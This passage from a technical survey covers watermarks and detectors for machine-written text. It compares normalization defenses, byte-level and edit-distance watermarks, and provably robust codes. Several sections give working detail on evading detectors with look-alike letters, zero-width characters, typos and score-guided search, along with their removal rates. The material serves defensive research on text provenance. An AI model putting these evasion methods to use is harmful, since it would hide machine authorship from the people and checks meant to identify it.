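and if N(x) splits into the tokens that the model originally generated. The equation means that normalization has to cancel the edit. The condition on the tokens is needed because a normalizer can also change text that nobody has edited. Li points out that exact recovery of the original text is sufficient for detection but not necessary. A watermark with some margin can lose a few tokens and still pass the threshold.

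A zero-width space inserted in "hug" is easy to undo. Once the normalizer deletes it, the tokenizer returns the original single token, and the score is exactly what it was before the insertion. This holds however many zero-width spaces the text contained.

A deleted letter is harder to restore. The word "hose" could be "house", "horse", "those" or "whose" with a letter missing, or the writer may have meant "hose". No rule that looks only at this word can always recover the original, and a spelling checker will probably leave it alone because it is a correctly spelled word.

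Imperfect correction can still help. The earlier 100-token text has 75 green tokens and a z-score of 5, with a context width of 1. If missing letters split ten of its tokens in two, z falls to 3.81. If a spelling checker then restores seven of the words and turns the other three into wrong words of one token each, z rises to 4.7. Even ten wrong guesses would give 4.0, slightly more than with the typos left in, because each guess replaces two tokens with one.

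Normalization can also lower the score of an unedited text. Suppose ten of the 100 tokens start with a capital letter and the detector lowercases everything. "The" and "the" are different tokens and may have different colours, so z falls from 5 to about 4. The generator can avoid this by computing the watermark on the normalized text, as one of the schemes below does.

### What each operation repairs and damages

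| Operation | Edits it cancels | Edits it misses | Ordinary text it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting invisible characters | Zero-width insertions | All visible edits | Khmer, Persian, joined emoji |
| Unicode compatibility normalization (NFKC) | Ligatures, full-width letters | Look-alikes from other alphabets | Superscripts: x² becomes x2 |
| Folding look-alikes | Substitutions listed in its table | Substitutions missing from the table | Russian and Greek, names, web addresses, code |
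| Case folding | Swapped capitals | All other edits | "US" and "us", names, code |
| Whitespace folding | Repeated or unusual spaces | A space inside a word, a missing space | Indented code, verse, tables |
| Spelling correction | Many typos | Typos that form another word | Names, dialect, technical terms, code |
| Reading a rendered image | Invisible characters, perfect look-alikes | Visible typos | Anything the software misreads |

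**Invisible characters** are the easiest to remove. When Shill and Nandi cleaned RAID texts that had zero-width spaces around every character, 97% of the documents matched the originals byte for byte. The rest differed only because NFKC, another cleaning step, had changed characters already in the original. Many normalizers delete all of Unicode's format characters, which include zero-width spaces and the marks that control the direction of Hebrew and Arabic text.

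**NFKC** is a standard procedure that most programming languages provide. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonical equivalence covers different ways to store the same character, such as "é" as one code or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers variant forms, such as the single character that joins "f" and "i". NFKC merges characters that are equivalent in either sense. It does not change the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", because they are different letters from different alphabets.

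Creanga and Dinu found that their RoBERTa classifier missed 41% of machine-written texts containing look-alike letters, with or without NFKC normalization. It missed 2% after the foreign letters were converted to Latin ones using a table of common look-alikes.

NFKC also leaves accented letters unchanged, so it does not reverse the substitutions in the watermark experiments that used Latin letters with a small accent. *DeBERTa-ConPara* describes a normalizer that splits such letters into a base letter and a mark, then deletes the mark. This reverses the substitution but also turns "résumé" into "resume".

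**Folding look-alikes** requires a table that maps each foreign character to a letter. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 pairs with the Unicode Consortium's full list, which has 1,861 entries for plain English letters and symbols. On RAID, the short table reversed 99.3% of the substitutions and the full list reversed 99.9%. But the full list changed 15.3% of the unaltered documents, compared with 2.8% for the short table. The full list maps many characters to the same letter, so it restores some incorrectly. For example, it turns a look-alike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l".

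The short table worked so well because it covers the characters RAID's edits use. On DetectRL it reversed only 61.8% of the substitutions, while the full list reversed 98.0%. A provider who does not know which characters an editor will choose should expect a short table's reversal rate to be closer to 61.8%.

*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) warns that using a table to replace lookalike characters unconditionally also alters human-written web addresses, code and names. The damage would be much worse in Russian. Every letter in "оса" (wasp) has a Latin lookalike, so the table would turn the word into the Latin letters "oca", which mean nothing in Russian. A detector could limit the damage by converting only words that mix alphabets, but it would then miss a short word in which someone had replaced every letter.

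**Case and whitespace folding** cancel simpler edits. Li also proposes case folding against forgery, where someone changes capitals in ordinary text until it appears to carry a watermark. Whitespace folding matters greatly to some detectors. In Shill and Nandi's test, the RoBERTa classifier caught no machine-written texts that had extra spaces, even after they had cleaned up the characters. Collapsing the spaces as well brought it back to 90% of its usual detection rate. But collapsing repeated spaces does not remove a single space in the middle of a word, because it looks like any other space.

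Li tested a more drastic filter that keeps only letters. It removes any inserted punctuation, digits or emoji, but it also makes "$5" and "$50" identical. Li considers it unsuitable for code and for text where numbers matter.

**Spelling correction** requires guessing the intended word. It also makes a person's writing more predictable, so an AI-text detector that classifies predictable text as machine-written could wrongly flag more people's work. Shill and Nandi did not include it in their cleaning.

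**Reading a rendered image** requires no character-mapping table. The detector renders the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so it works from roughly what a human reader sees. But OCR also makes mistakes. If it misreads one character in 200, it damages two or three tokens in an unedited 100-token text, and each mistake disturbs the watermark just as a typo would.

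Normalization should start with look-alike folding, because a spelling checker will not recognize a word with a Cyrillic letter in it.

### Simple look-alike edits against a watermark

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct test of normalization on a watermark. Their scheme, Cocktail, uses a form of SynthID-Text's tournament sampling to put two signals into every token. The robust signal depends on one preceding token and survives most edits, so the detector uses it to decide whether the text came from the model. The fragile signal depends on all the preceding text, so a single change disturbs it from that point on.

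Feng and colleagues replaced 30% of the eligible characters with look-alikes and compared three versions of the scheme. Their normalizer deletes invisible characters, applies NFKC, maps look-alikes to a common form using the Unicode list and an extra list, lowercases everything and collapses spaces. The table shows how many of the edited texts the detector still attributed to the model at a 1% false-positive rate, and how many it reported as tampered with even though a reader would see no change.

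| Where the scheme normalizes | Attributed to the model | Reported as tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Only at detection | 99.6% | 38.3% |
| At generation and detection | 100.0% | 1.0% |

Normalizing text only at detection restored attribution almost completely for the robust signal. The normalizer also changes capitals and punctuation that the model wrote, but enough of the robust signal remains in the 300 tokens that the detector scores. With the fragile signal, one changed character disturbs everything after it, so normalization works only if the generator already uses the normalized text to compute each token's signal.

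In one example, a text had a robust score of 11.29. With normalization at both ends, replacing 81 of its characters with look-alikes did not change the score. A version that used the raw tokens scored 1.81, too low for attribution.

This is strong evidence that a watermark can survive look-alike characters that its normalizer covers. But it concerns one scheme, and the editor did not look for characters missing from the table.

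### Costs and gains for green-list watermarks

Li tested KGW and Unigram against an editor who did adapt. The models were Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, with up to 200 tokens per answer, 128 prompts and three different keys. A search program saw the detector's score and could choose among typos, deletions, swapped letters, zero-width characters and look-alikes. When the detector normalized its input, the search took this into account. It could alter 5% of the words, roughly seven in a 200-token text. The table gives the AUC before and after the attack:

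| Model and watermark | No defense | Deleting characters | Unicode normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, KGW | 0.857 → 0.237 | 0.850 → 0.259 | 0.857 → 0.274 |
| Qwen, Unigram | 0.799 → 0.374 | 0.799 → 0.410 | 0.799 → 0.409 |
| Gemma, KGW | 0.894 → 0.336 | 0.892 → 0.362 | 0.894 → 0.373 |
| Gemma, Unigram | 0.857 → 0.461 | 0.856 → 0.489 | 0.857 → 0.495 |

Neither method reduced detection much on unedited text. Deletion lowered KGW's AUC by 0.007 on Qwen and 0.002 on Gemma, and Unicode normalization did not lower any AUC. Deletion may sometimes remove a character that the model wrote, which would affect KGW more than Unigram because Unigram ignores context. The prompts asked for ordinary writing, so the results do not cover code or texts in several scripts.

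The gain under attack was also small, between 0.022 and 0.037. All the AUCs remained below 0.5, worse than guessing. When the search could alter 30% of the words, no AUC exceeded 0.011, with or without a defense.

Normalization can cancel zero-width characters and look-alikes, but it helped little here because the search program could switch to typos, deletions and swaps, which normalization leaves in place. The program also received the exact score after every attempt, which is much more information than most editors would have. Li also used a weak watermark (δ = 1 instead of the usual 2), which left little margin. The same defenses would probably work much better against someone who inserts look-alikes at random, but Li did not report that test.

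The edits that beat the defenses also made the texts noticeably less predictable. With Unigram and deletion, the attack raised their perplexity by a factor of 1.9 on Qwen and 2.5 on Gemma.

### Four defenses against adaptive edits

Zhang and colleagues also tested four defenses, one at a time: spelling correction with LanguageTool, OCR with Tesseract, deletion of anomalous characters, and Unicode normalization with a standard Python module. The attacker knew which defense the detector used. At each position, the attacker could combine several changes, such as a typo and a look-alike character in the same word, and chose the combination that the defense altered least. The attacker then used a model trained to imitate the detector to select up to 10% of the tokens for editing.

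These are the removal rates in percent. The top row shows their earlier guided attack on an undefended detector, for comparison.

| Defense | KGW | SynthID-Text | Unigram | DIP | Unbias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 36 | 75 | 90 | 87 | 66 |
| Spelling correction | 43 | 40 | 87 | 89 | 89 | 70 |
| OCR | 50 | 54 | 48 | 95 | 93 | 68 |
| Deletion | 30 | 33 | 76 | 91 | 86 | 63 |
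| Unicode normalization | 45 | 43 | 70 | 92 | 87 | 67 |

No defense brought the average share of watermarks removed much below 66%. Three defenses did lower the share removed by the edits designed to beat them: deletion from 73% to 63%, Unicode normalization from 74% to 67%, and spelling correction from 74% to 70%. OCR raised the share for its own set of edits from 64% to 68%.

Zhang and colleagues take the OCR result as a sign that the edits cause reading errors. This is plausible, but they do not report how often the OCR detector misses unedited watermarked texts. If Tesseract makes enough mistakes on clean text, some of the missed watermarks are due to the defense rather than the edits. A spelling checker that "corrects" unusual names could cause misses in the same way.

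They also did not test random, non-adaptive edits against a defended detector. Their large tests of such edits all use undefended detectors, so their results don't show how many careless attempts normalization would stop. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it could stop nearly all of those that use look-alike characters.

The Unicode normalization result is less informative than it appears, because normalization without a look-alike table would miss many look-alike characters even if the editor did not know about the defense. A detector with such a table would be much harder to evade.

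### Whether every fixed defense can fail

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these experiments that for any fixed defense, some editing strategy can bypass it, which they call an adversarial dilemma. They argue that complicated edits make the original word ambiguous, so a defense that removes a suspicious character may still not recover the right token.

The demonstration covers four tools, with no proof for others. Without a limit on the edits, the general claim is true but not very useful, since anyone can get past a character normalizer by rewriting the whole text. It would be more useful to know whether small edits that readers would not notice can always get past it.

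Li proves that a detector that scores only the normalized text gives the same score to any two texts that normalize to the same string, however many characters differ between them. An editor who uses only characters that the normalizer deletes or folds therefore cannot lower the score. To succeed, that editor has to use a character the normalizer does not cover or make a change that survives normalization, such as a typo.

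Zhang and colleagues have a better case for typos, because a typo can turn several different words into the same string, such as "hose". A spell checker that uses the rest of the sentence would often recover the original word, but someone editing the text can look for places where it fails.

Their experiments don't show how well a combination of defenses would work. One of their examples changes "compound" into "compiund" and also replaces a letter with a look-alike. A spelling checker may fail on the foreign letter, and a look-alike table would leave the typo. If the detector restores the original letter before correcting the spelling, it should easily recover "compound". An editor who knew about this combination could adapt to it too, but would have fewer edits to choose from.

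A good normalizer therefore makes removal more damaging to the text, because the editor has to use visible errors instead of invisible characters. The 15 people who rated edited texts for Zhang and colleagues saw random character edits rather than the combined, adaptive ones, so nobody has measured how badly the adaptive edits read. Normalization is most useful against people who want to keep the exact wording, since anyone else can have a language model rewrite the text.

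### Reporting tampering instead of repairing it

A detector can also flag suspicious characters and pass the text to a person, without trying to restore the original. Creanga and Dinu note that Unicode analysis finds look-alike characters easily. For example, an English word with one Cyrillic letter is hard to explain as ordinary spelling.

A report of unusual characters is weak evidence about who wrote the text, because these characters also have innocent causes. It does not cover typos, which contain only ordinary letters.

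In principle, Cocktail's fragile signal covers these cases too, because any edit that the normalizer fails to cancel changes the normalized text and so weakens the fragile signal. The detector first checks the robust signal and reports no watermark if that signal is too weak. Otherwise, it checks the fragile signal and reports the text as intact or tampered with.

Feng and colleagues tested this with random token replacements and with word changes that reversed the sentiment of a text. With thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of intact texts, the detector flagged 89.5% to 100% of the altered texts as tampered with, depending on the model, the prompts and the strength of the two signals. Ordinary watermarks, which have only one signal, reached at most 23.1%. In one example, changing nine of 200 words left the robust score at 10.63 but lowered the fragile score from 9.63 to −0.78.

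The detector catches most tampering only if the fragile signal depends on a long stretch of preceding text. It caught 88.0% of the tampered texts when the signal depended on the last 200 characters, compared with 7.0% for 40 characters. Edits near the end of a text are still hard to catch because little text follows them.

A removal attack still succeeds if the edits destroy the robust signal as well, because the detector then reports no watermark at all. Tamper reporting works in the middle range, where someone has changed the text but not enough to hide where it came from. Feng and colleagues did not test typos or edits designed to get past their normalizer, so the size of that range for character edits is unknown. A report of tampering also does not distinguish an attack from an honest correction, so an author who fixes one wrong date in a watermarked draft may get the same verdict as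 someone who adds a false quotation.

### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors do not need the original tokens, since no secret signal depends on them. They need text similar to what their developers used to set the threshold, and simple cleaning has worked well for producing it.

Shill and Nandi cleaned the altered RAID texts and scored them again with the same nine detectors and thresholds. The table shows the detection rate for machine-written texts as a percentage of the rate on unaltered text. Each range covers all nine detectors.

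| Edits | Short look-alike table | Full Unicode list | Short table and space folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width spaces | 100 | 100–102 | 99–100 |
| Look-alikes | 86–104 | 80–105 | 86–103 |
| Extra spaces | 0–92 | 92–101 | 90–100 |
| Detectors that flagged more unaltered human texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Cleaning the text also protected human writers. Zero-width spaces had made the average log-probability detector flag 98% of human texts, and after cleaning it flagged 1%. The full Unicode list was a worse choice than the short table because it was no better at restoring detection of text with look-alike characters for most detectors, and it increased false accusations for four detectors.

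Normalization restored less of the signal on DetectRL, where detection of texts with look-alike characters returned to between 16% and 91% of its usual level. The look-alike edits in that collection also replace whole words, and a character table cannot restore those words.

Cui and colleagues used a stricter threshold, set to flag only 0.1% of human texts. At that threshold, Binoculars caught 75.5% of unedited machine-written texts, but only 4.2% of those with look-alike characters and 2.0% of those with zero-width spaces. Normalization raised the last two rates to 56.3% and 62.0%. It added no false alarms on 7,521 human documents, of which Binoculars flagged 7 both before and after.

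The remaining gap to 75.5% could be due to the samples rather than incomplete cleaning. Each percentage is based on only about 50 texts, and the groups contain different texts, some from models whose writing is harder to detect. Shill and Nandi used the same texts in every condition, and Binoculars recovered 97% of its detection rate on look-alike characters and all of it on zero-width spaces.

Trained classifiers raise the additional question of whether to clean the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* compares all four combinations on RAID's official test set. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts caught at a false-positive rate of 1%:

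| Training text | Text at detection | Unaltered texts | All texts, including altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 97.2 | 93.8 |
| Raw | Normalized | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Normalized | Raw | 95.3 | 79.5 |
| Normalized | Normalized | 95.4 | 94.5 |

The best combination was to train on raw text and normalize only at detection. RAID's training data contains several altered copies of each document, and normalization turns many of them back into the same text, which leaves the classifier fewer altered examples to learn from. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct texts remained after normalization.

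In the paper, normalization raised detection of texts with look-alike characters from 11.05% to 96.98%, and of texts with zero-width spaces from 1.12% to the same level. The low starting figures fit the classifier that was trained on normalized text and then given raw text. They can't come from the classifier trained and run on raw text, because two such failures among twelve kinds of text would have pulled its average far below 93.8%. For a classifier that has seen altered examples in training, normalization adds a smaller but useful gain, from 93.8% to 96.6% overall.

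Replacing words with synonyms still helps text evade detection after normalization. In Shill and Nandi's test, changing about a fifth of the words cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, and normalization restored none of the original words. At Cui and colleagues' stricter threshold, Binoculars with normalization caught 14.5% of texts with synonyms and 45.9% of paraphrased texts.

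## Watermarks scored on bytes, characters or edit distance

Normalization is meant to restore the tokens that the model generated. A watermark can also carry its signal on something smaller or more flexible than tokens, so that a small edit does less damage. When Li inserted one zero-width space into each of 100 texts, an average of three token IDs changed per text. The visible letters stayed the same, so a detector that scored letters and skipped invisible characters would have returned the same result.

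The model still outputs tokens, but the generating program can look up which characters each candidate token spells and favor tokens whose characters carry the signal. The detector reads the text's characters directly, without running a tokenizer.

### Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking

Li's scheme, Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking (TI-WM), is a green-list watermark on bytes. At each step of generation:

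1. A normalizer deletes whitespace and invisible formatting characters from the text so far, and the program converts the rest to UTF-8 bytes. An English letter is one byte.
2. A hash of the secret key and the last L bytes selects a green set from the 256 possible byte values. The main version uses L = 1, so the green set for each letter depends only on the letter before it.
3. The program checks the bytes of every candidate token in order. If more than half of them are green, it adds δ to the token's logit.
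4. The model draws a token as usual.

Suppose the text ends in "in" and one candidate is " the". The program drops the space and checks whether "t" is in the green set for "n", "h" in the set for "t", and "e" in the set for "h". If two of the three are green, " the" gets the bonus.

The detector normalizes the text in the same way, counts the green bytes and computes the usual green-list z-score, with γ replaced by p, the share of green bytes expected in ordinary text. Li estimates p from human writing because a key may make a language's common letter pairs green more often than intended. The formula treats bytes as independent, but the model chooses all the bytes of a token together, so scoring several times as many bytes as tokens doesn't provide several times as much evidence.

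### What the scheme guarantees

TI-WM scores only normalized text, so edits that its normalizer removes do not affect the score. The default normalizer removes zero-width characters and extra spaces but does not convert look-alike letters.

For all other edits, Li proves a limit on how many green bytes can be lost. A byte's colour depends on that byte and the L bytes before it, so changing one byte affects the colour of at most L+1 bytes. Replacing r neighbouring bytes can remove at most r+L green ones, however the tokenizer would have split the result. With L = 1, a one-letter typo removes at most two green bytes, and a swap of two neighbouring letters removes at most three.

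From this limit, Li derives an edit radius, the number of edits that are certain to leave the watermark detectable. With p = 0.5 and L = 1, a constructed text with 800 scored bytes, 480 of them green, has a z-score of 5.66. To exceed z = 4, it needs more than 400 + 4 × √200 = 456.6 green bytes, so it can lose 23. Each one-byte substitution removes at most two green bytes, which gives a radius of 11. A Cyrillic look-alike replaces one byte with two, which also lengthens the text and raises the threshold slightly, so the radius for look-alikes is nine.

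In this worst case, every edit destroys two green bytes and creates none. An editor who knows nothing about the key would replace two windows that are green 60% of the time with two that are green 50% of the time, losing 0.2 green bytes per edit on average. That editor would need well over a hundred edits to bring the text down to the threshold.

The radius depends on how much signal the text had before any edits. In Li's experiments with one key and a limit of 200 tokens, only 40 of 128 texts from Qwen3-8B and 45 of 128 from Gemma 4 E4B passed z = 4 before editing, so the median radius was zero. With a limit of 400 tokens, the median rose to 6 substitutions on Qwen and 12 on Gemma. Editing 5% of the words in a text of that length changes about a dozen words, so the median guarantee on Qwen does not cover even one changed letter per edited word.

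### TI-WM against an adaptive editor

Li attacked TI-WM with the same search program that defeated the defended token-level watermarks in the previous section. These are the AUCs, with Unigram and character deletion for comparison:

| Model and watermark | Unedited | 5% of words edited | 30% of words edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TI-WM | 0.754 | 0.530 | 0.080 |
| Qwen, Unigram | 0.799 | 0.410 | 0.003 |
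| Gemma, TI-WM | 0.848 | 0.664 | 0.113 |
| Gemma, Unigram | 0.856 | 0.489 | 0.006 |

TI-WM does better under attack on both models, although its unedited texts are no easier to detect. The comparison is slightly uneven because Li gave TI-WM a stronger bias (δ = 1.25 instead of 1). When the program could edit only 2% of the words, TI-WM's lead on Qwen shrank to 0.028, which could be due to chance.

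The effect on text quality differed between the models. On Qwen, both watermarks raised average perplexity by 5% to 6%. On Gemma, Unigram raised it by 19% and TI-WM multiplied it by 2.34. A few extreme texts can dominate such an average. In one Gemma test with a weaker bias, a single text accounted for 65% of the summed perplexity. The average in that test was 5.57 times the normal level, but the geometric mean, which gives outliers less weight, was 1.10 times. Li examined the texts with the highest perplexity and found that some had stray endings and repeated punctuation, while others read like ordinary prose. The typical loss of quality may therefore be modest, but nobody has asked people to rate these texts.

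To check whether the smaller unit explains the gain, Li built four watermarks with a shared hash and generation rule that differ in what they score. These are the AUCs before and after edits to 5% of the words:

| Scored unit | Qwen, unedited | Qwen, edited | Gemma, unedited | Gemma, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.809 | 0.205 | 0.886 | 0.331 |
| Word | 0.793 | 0.214 | 0.886 | 0.308 |
| Character | 0.721 | 0.493 | 0.837 | 0.641 |
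| Byte | 0.721 | 0.467 | 0.831 | 0.606 |

Characters do at least as well as bytes. The two are nearly identical in plain English text and differ mainly when an editor inserts foreign characters that take several bytes. Both keep much more of their ranking ability than tokens or words do, which is consistent with small units limiting the damage. However, they start from a lower AUC, and one letter of context covers much less text than one word.

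Visible insertions defeat the default version. When a program added punctuation, digits or emoji at up to 30% of the gaps between words, the AUC on Qwen fell from 0.732 to 0.002. The letters-only filter described in the previous section removes every inserted character, and the AUC with the filter stayed at 0.773. But the filter does not protect against typos, and under the main attack at 5% it did slightly worse than the default version on both models.

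### Better ranking without usable detection

An AUC below 0.5, like Unigram's after the attack, means that the search kept lowering the score after the signal was gone. On Qwen, neither Unigram (0.410) nor TI-WM (0.530) still works as a detector. Even the better result on Gemma, an AUC of 0.664, would be of little practical use. If the scores of ordinary and edited texts follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to catching about 4% of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. By the same calculation, TI-WM would catch only about 9% of Qwen's unedited texts.

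In Li's own tests, two earlier versions of the detector caught none of 128 watermarked texts at a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. Li also set a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of human texts, using film reviews and Wikipedia articles in three languages. When one of these four sources was left out of the calibration data, the detector flagged up to 8.8% of the human texts from that source, and the letters-only version flagged up to 28.4%.

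The one-byte context is probably part of the reason. A few hundred letter pairs make up most of the text in any language, and each pair always has the same colour under a given key. If the key happens to colour the common French pairs green, French texts in general will score too high. Counting each distinct pair only once lowered the worst rate from 8.8% to 0.5%.

### ByteMark and unknown tokenizers

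Wang and Li designed ByteMark so that someone with the key can check a text for the watermark without knowing which model wrote it. Their keyed function takes the last eight bytes and a possible next byte, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. A candidate token's score is the average of these numbers over its bytes. ByteMark adds δ = 2 to the logits of the highest-scoring quarter of the vocabulary.

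The detector recomputes the numbers from the published bytes. It counts each distinct combination of context and byte once, averages the m resulting numbers to get ū, and computes

z = √(12m) · (ū − ½)

If the keyed function is indistinguishable from true randomness, the m numbers for a text written without knowledge of the key should behave like independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. Their sum follows the Irwin–Hall distribution, which has an exact formula for every m. With two draws, for example, the sum exceeds 1.86 about 1% of the time. A provider can therefore calculate a threshold for any text length and false-positive rate without collecting human texts. For texts longer than a few dozen bytes, the distribution is close to normal.

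On five collections of human writing in English, Chinese and German, z exceeded 2 in 1.9% to 2.4% of cases, close to the 2.3% that the bell curve predicts. A version that counted every repeat of a combination flagged 5.1% of the Chinese texts. The longer context probably also helps, since eight-byte sequences recur much less often than single letters.

Wang and Li then tested token-level detectors with the wrong tokenizer, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The KGW detector caught 99.6% of texts when it used the tokenizer that had generated them, but only 1.3% to 1.7% with five other tokenizers, depending on the collection. SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 100% to 0.6%. With the wrong tokenizer, both detectors flagged watermarked text about as often as they would flag human text. ByteMark, which has no tokenizer, caught 99.5%.

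A detector could also try every likely tokenizer in turn. With six candidates and no correction, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to between 5.4% and 5.8%. Testing each candidate at one sixth of 1% corrects this, with little loss of detection power if the watermark is strong, because the required z rises only from 2.33 to 2.93. Even with the 35 tokenizers in Wang and Li's survey, it would be about 3.4. A more serious problem is that the list may not include the tokenizer that generated the text, perhaps because the model is proprietary. The search then fails to detect the watermark, however strong it is.

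ByteMark also works when several models write one document. Three models with different tokenizers each wrote a section under the same key, and the signal continued across all three. A KGW detector found it only in the section that matched its tokenizer. However, all participating companies have to share one key, so a leak at any of them exposes everyone's watermark.

ByteMark does not depend on the tokenizer, but character edits can still weaken it. Wang and Li did not test such edits. With a context of eight bytes, a one-letter typo can change nine scores, compared with two in TI-WM. In a sample of 50 watermarked texts, the average text had 417 distinct combinations and the median z was 4.81. Ten isolated typos by someone without the key would replace up to 90 of those scores with random ones, reducing z by about a fifth, to about 3.8. Ten whole-token replacements have a similar effect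 on the 100-token green-list text in the worked example.

Invisible characters are a greater danger, because ByteMark scores the published bytes without normalizing them. If someone put a zero-width space after every letter, nearly every context would contain bytes that were not there during generation, and the signal would disappear. A provider could fix this by deleting invisible characters before detection.

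Wang and Li tested only larger edits. When they randomly deleted 15% of the words, or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the text, the AUCs of ByteMark, KGW and SynthID-Text all stayed above 0.99. When a paraphrasing model rewrote the texts without adding a new watermark, ByteMark's AUC fell to 0.75 and KGW's to 0.86.

ByteMark's far higher detection rates are not comparable with TI-WM's because the experiments used different models and settings. Wang and Li used a stronger watermark bias and small base models that sampled from their whole vocabulary, which produces unpredictable text that is easier to watermark. Li used instruction-tuned models with sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens.

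### Aligning a text with its key by edit distance

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, still put the signal on tokens but remove the dependence on earlier tokens. Their key is a long list of random elements. For each text, the provider starts at a random point in the list and uses one element per token, in order. In EXP, the stronger of their two sampling methods, each element contains a random number for every token in the vocabulary. EXP combines these numbers with the model's probabilities so that, averaged over random keys, every token keeps its original probability. The other method, ITS, also preserves these probabilities on average, but uses a single random number per element and a shuffled vocabulary.

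Since no token's signal depends on its neighbours, an edit damages only the tokens it changes, but it can still shift every token after them. Suppose key elements 1 to 6 produced the tokens A to F, and a look-alike character splits C into X, Y and Z. A detector that compares position by position would now match D with element 6 instead of 4, and every later token would also be off by two. The ITS-edit and EXP-edit versions instead compute a form of edit distance that allows skipping a token or a key element for a fixed penalty. They can therefore match X with element 3, skip Y and Z, and match D with element 4.

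The detector tries every starting point in the key and keeps the best alignment. To judge whether the match is better than chance, it repeats the comparison with random keys and counts how often one fits at least as well. This is slow, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the text and the length of the key, and with the square of the length of the blocks that the detector aligns. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) notes that a longer key allows more varied text but makes detection slower and weaker. With the 256-element key used in most of Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments, a given prompt can produce at most 256 different texts, and the first repeat is likely after about 16 to 20 requests.

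Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the EXP watermark from 35 tokens (p ≤ 0.01) in texts by OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B after randomly editing 40% to 50% of the tokens. EXP and EXP-edit were about equally robust to substitutions, but EXP-edit was far more robust to insertions and deletions. They did not test character edits. If look-alike characters split ten tokens of a 100-token text into three each, 30 of the resulting 120 tokens (25%) would be foreign. EXP-edit should therefore handle this well on similar models, provided the editor has no access to the detector. It still needs the right tokenizer. In Wang and Li's test, EXP detection fell from 99.9% to between 1.2% and 1.6% with the wrong one.

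The theorems behind the method guarantee much less than the experiments show. They count edits in tokens, apply to ITS rather than EXP, and assume the editor does not know the key. They place no special demand on vocabulary size, but they require unpredictable text. Kuditipudi and colleagues measure unpredictability with the watermark potential α, which is one minus the average probability of the tokens the model chose. It is zero if the model has only one possible token at each step.

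For an unedited text of m tokens and a key of n elements, with n at least m, they prove that the chance of a random key fitting as well as the true one is at most about

2n · exp(−mα² / 288)

At α = 0.6, this falls below 1% only for texts of about 12,000 tokens, although 35 tokens were enough in the experiments. Substitutions lower α roughly in proportion to the share of tokens they replace, so replacing half the tokens roughly halves α and requires about four times as much text.

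The theorem for insertions and deletions is weaker still. It gives no guarantee once the share of edits reaches the order of 1/log k, where k is the length of the aligned blocks, so the tolerated share shrinks as the blocks grow. With the constants in the proof and α = 0.6, it covers fewer than three insertions or deletions per 10,000 tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not tight.

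Predictable text is also a problem in practice. The average watermark potential was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, but 0.28 for the instruction-tuned Alpaca-7B. Only about a quarter of Alpaca's answers, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, were detectable at p ≤ 0.01.

Li had even less success with EXP-edit on answers by Qwen3-8B. On 64 prompts, the AUC was 0.474 before any edits, which is indistinguishable from guessing. It fell to 0.098 after edits to 5% of the words, but this drop doesn't measure robustness because there was no detectable signal to remove. Li may also have implemented the weaker variant, since the paper describes inverse transform sampling, which Kuditipudi and colleagues use in ITS-edit, under the name EXP-edit. In their experiments, ITS needed two to three times as many tokens as EXP. There is therefore still no fair comparison between edit-distance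 alignment and byte scoring on instruction-following models.

### Codes with proved robustness to edits

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, prove that a watermark can survive insertions, deletions and substitutions that affect a fixed share of the text, however long the text is. The alignment theorem does not establish this. The proof allows the editor to choose the worst places for the edits but assumes the editor does not have the key. The paper includes no experiments.

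Golowich and Moitra start from a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. Ordinary versions handle flipped bits well but handle the shift caused by a missing bit badly. Golowich and Moitra avoid this by sending the positions of the ones instead of the bits. Suppose the codeword is 01101001, with ones at positions 2, 3, 5 and 8. The encoder might send the symbols 5, 2, 8, 3, and the decoder checks only which symbols appear, not their order. If someone deletes the 2, the decoder reads 00101001, which has one wrong bit and no shift. An inserted symbol also changes at most one bit, and a substitution at most two.

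The watermark uses a secret hash to assign each vocabulary token to one of the code's symbols. At every step, the program chooses a token that matches the next symbol if the model's probabilities allow it, and otherwise draws one in a way that preserves those probabilities. Predictable text causes many mismatches, so the code has to tolerate a very high error rate even if nobody edits the text. Golowich and Moitra achieve this by assigning several symbols to each position.

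The main theorem depends on three assumptions:

- **Cryptography:** there must be functions that read only a few bits of their input (at most the logarithm of its length) and still look random when someone sees their values on random inputs. This follows from standard conjectures about problems that are hard to learn.
- **Entropy:** the model's choices must contain at least a fixed share of the maximum randomness that the vocabulary allows.
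- **Vocabulary:** the number of tokens must grow as a power of the security parameter, the number that sets how hard the scheme is to break. The power itself grows as the text becomes more predictable.

Given these, no efficient program without the key can distinguish watermarked from ordinary output, even after many requests. This is stronger than the result from Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose guarantee of unchanged text covers only a single sample, or several that use separate parts of the key.

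The theorem counts edits in tokens, so again a look-alike character that splits one token into three counts as three edits. Golowich and Moitra also count retokenization mismatches as edits and expect few of them.

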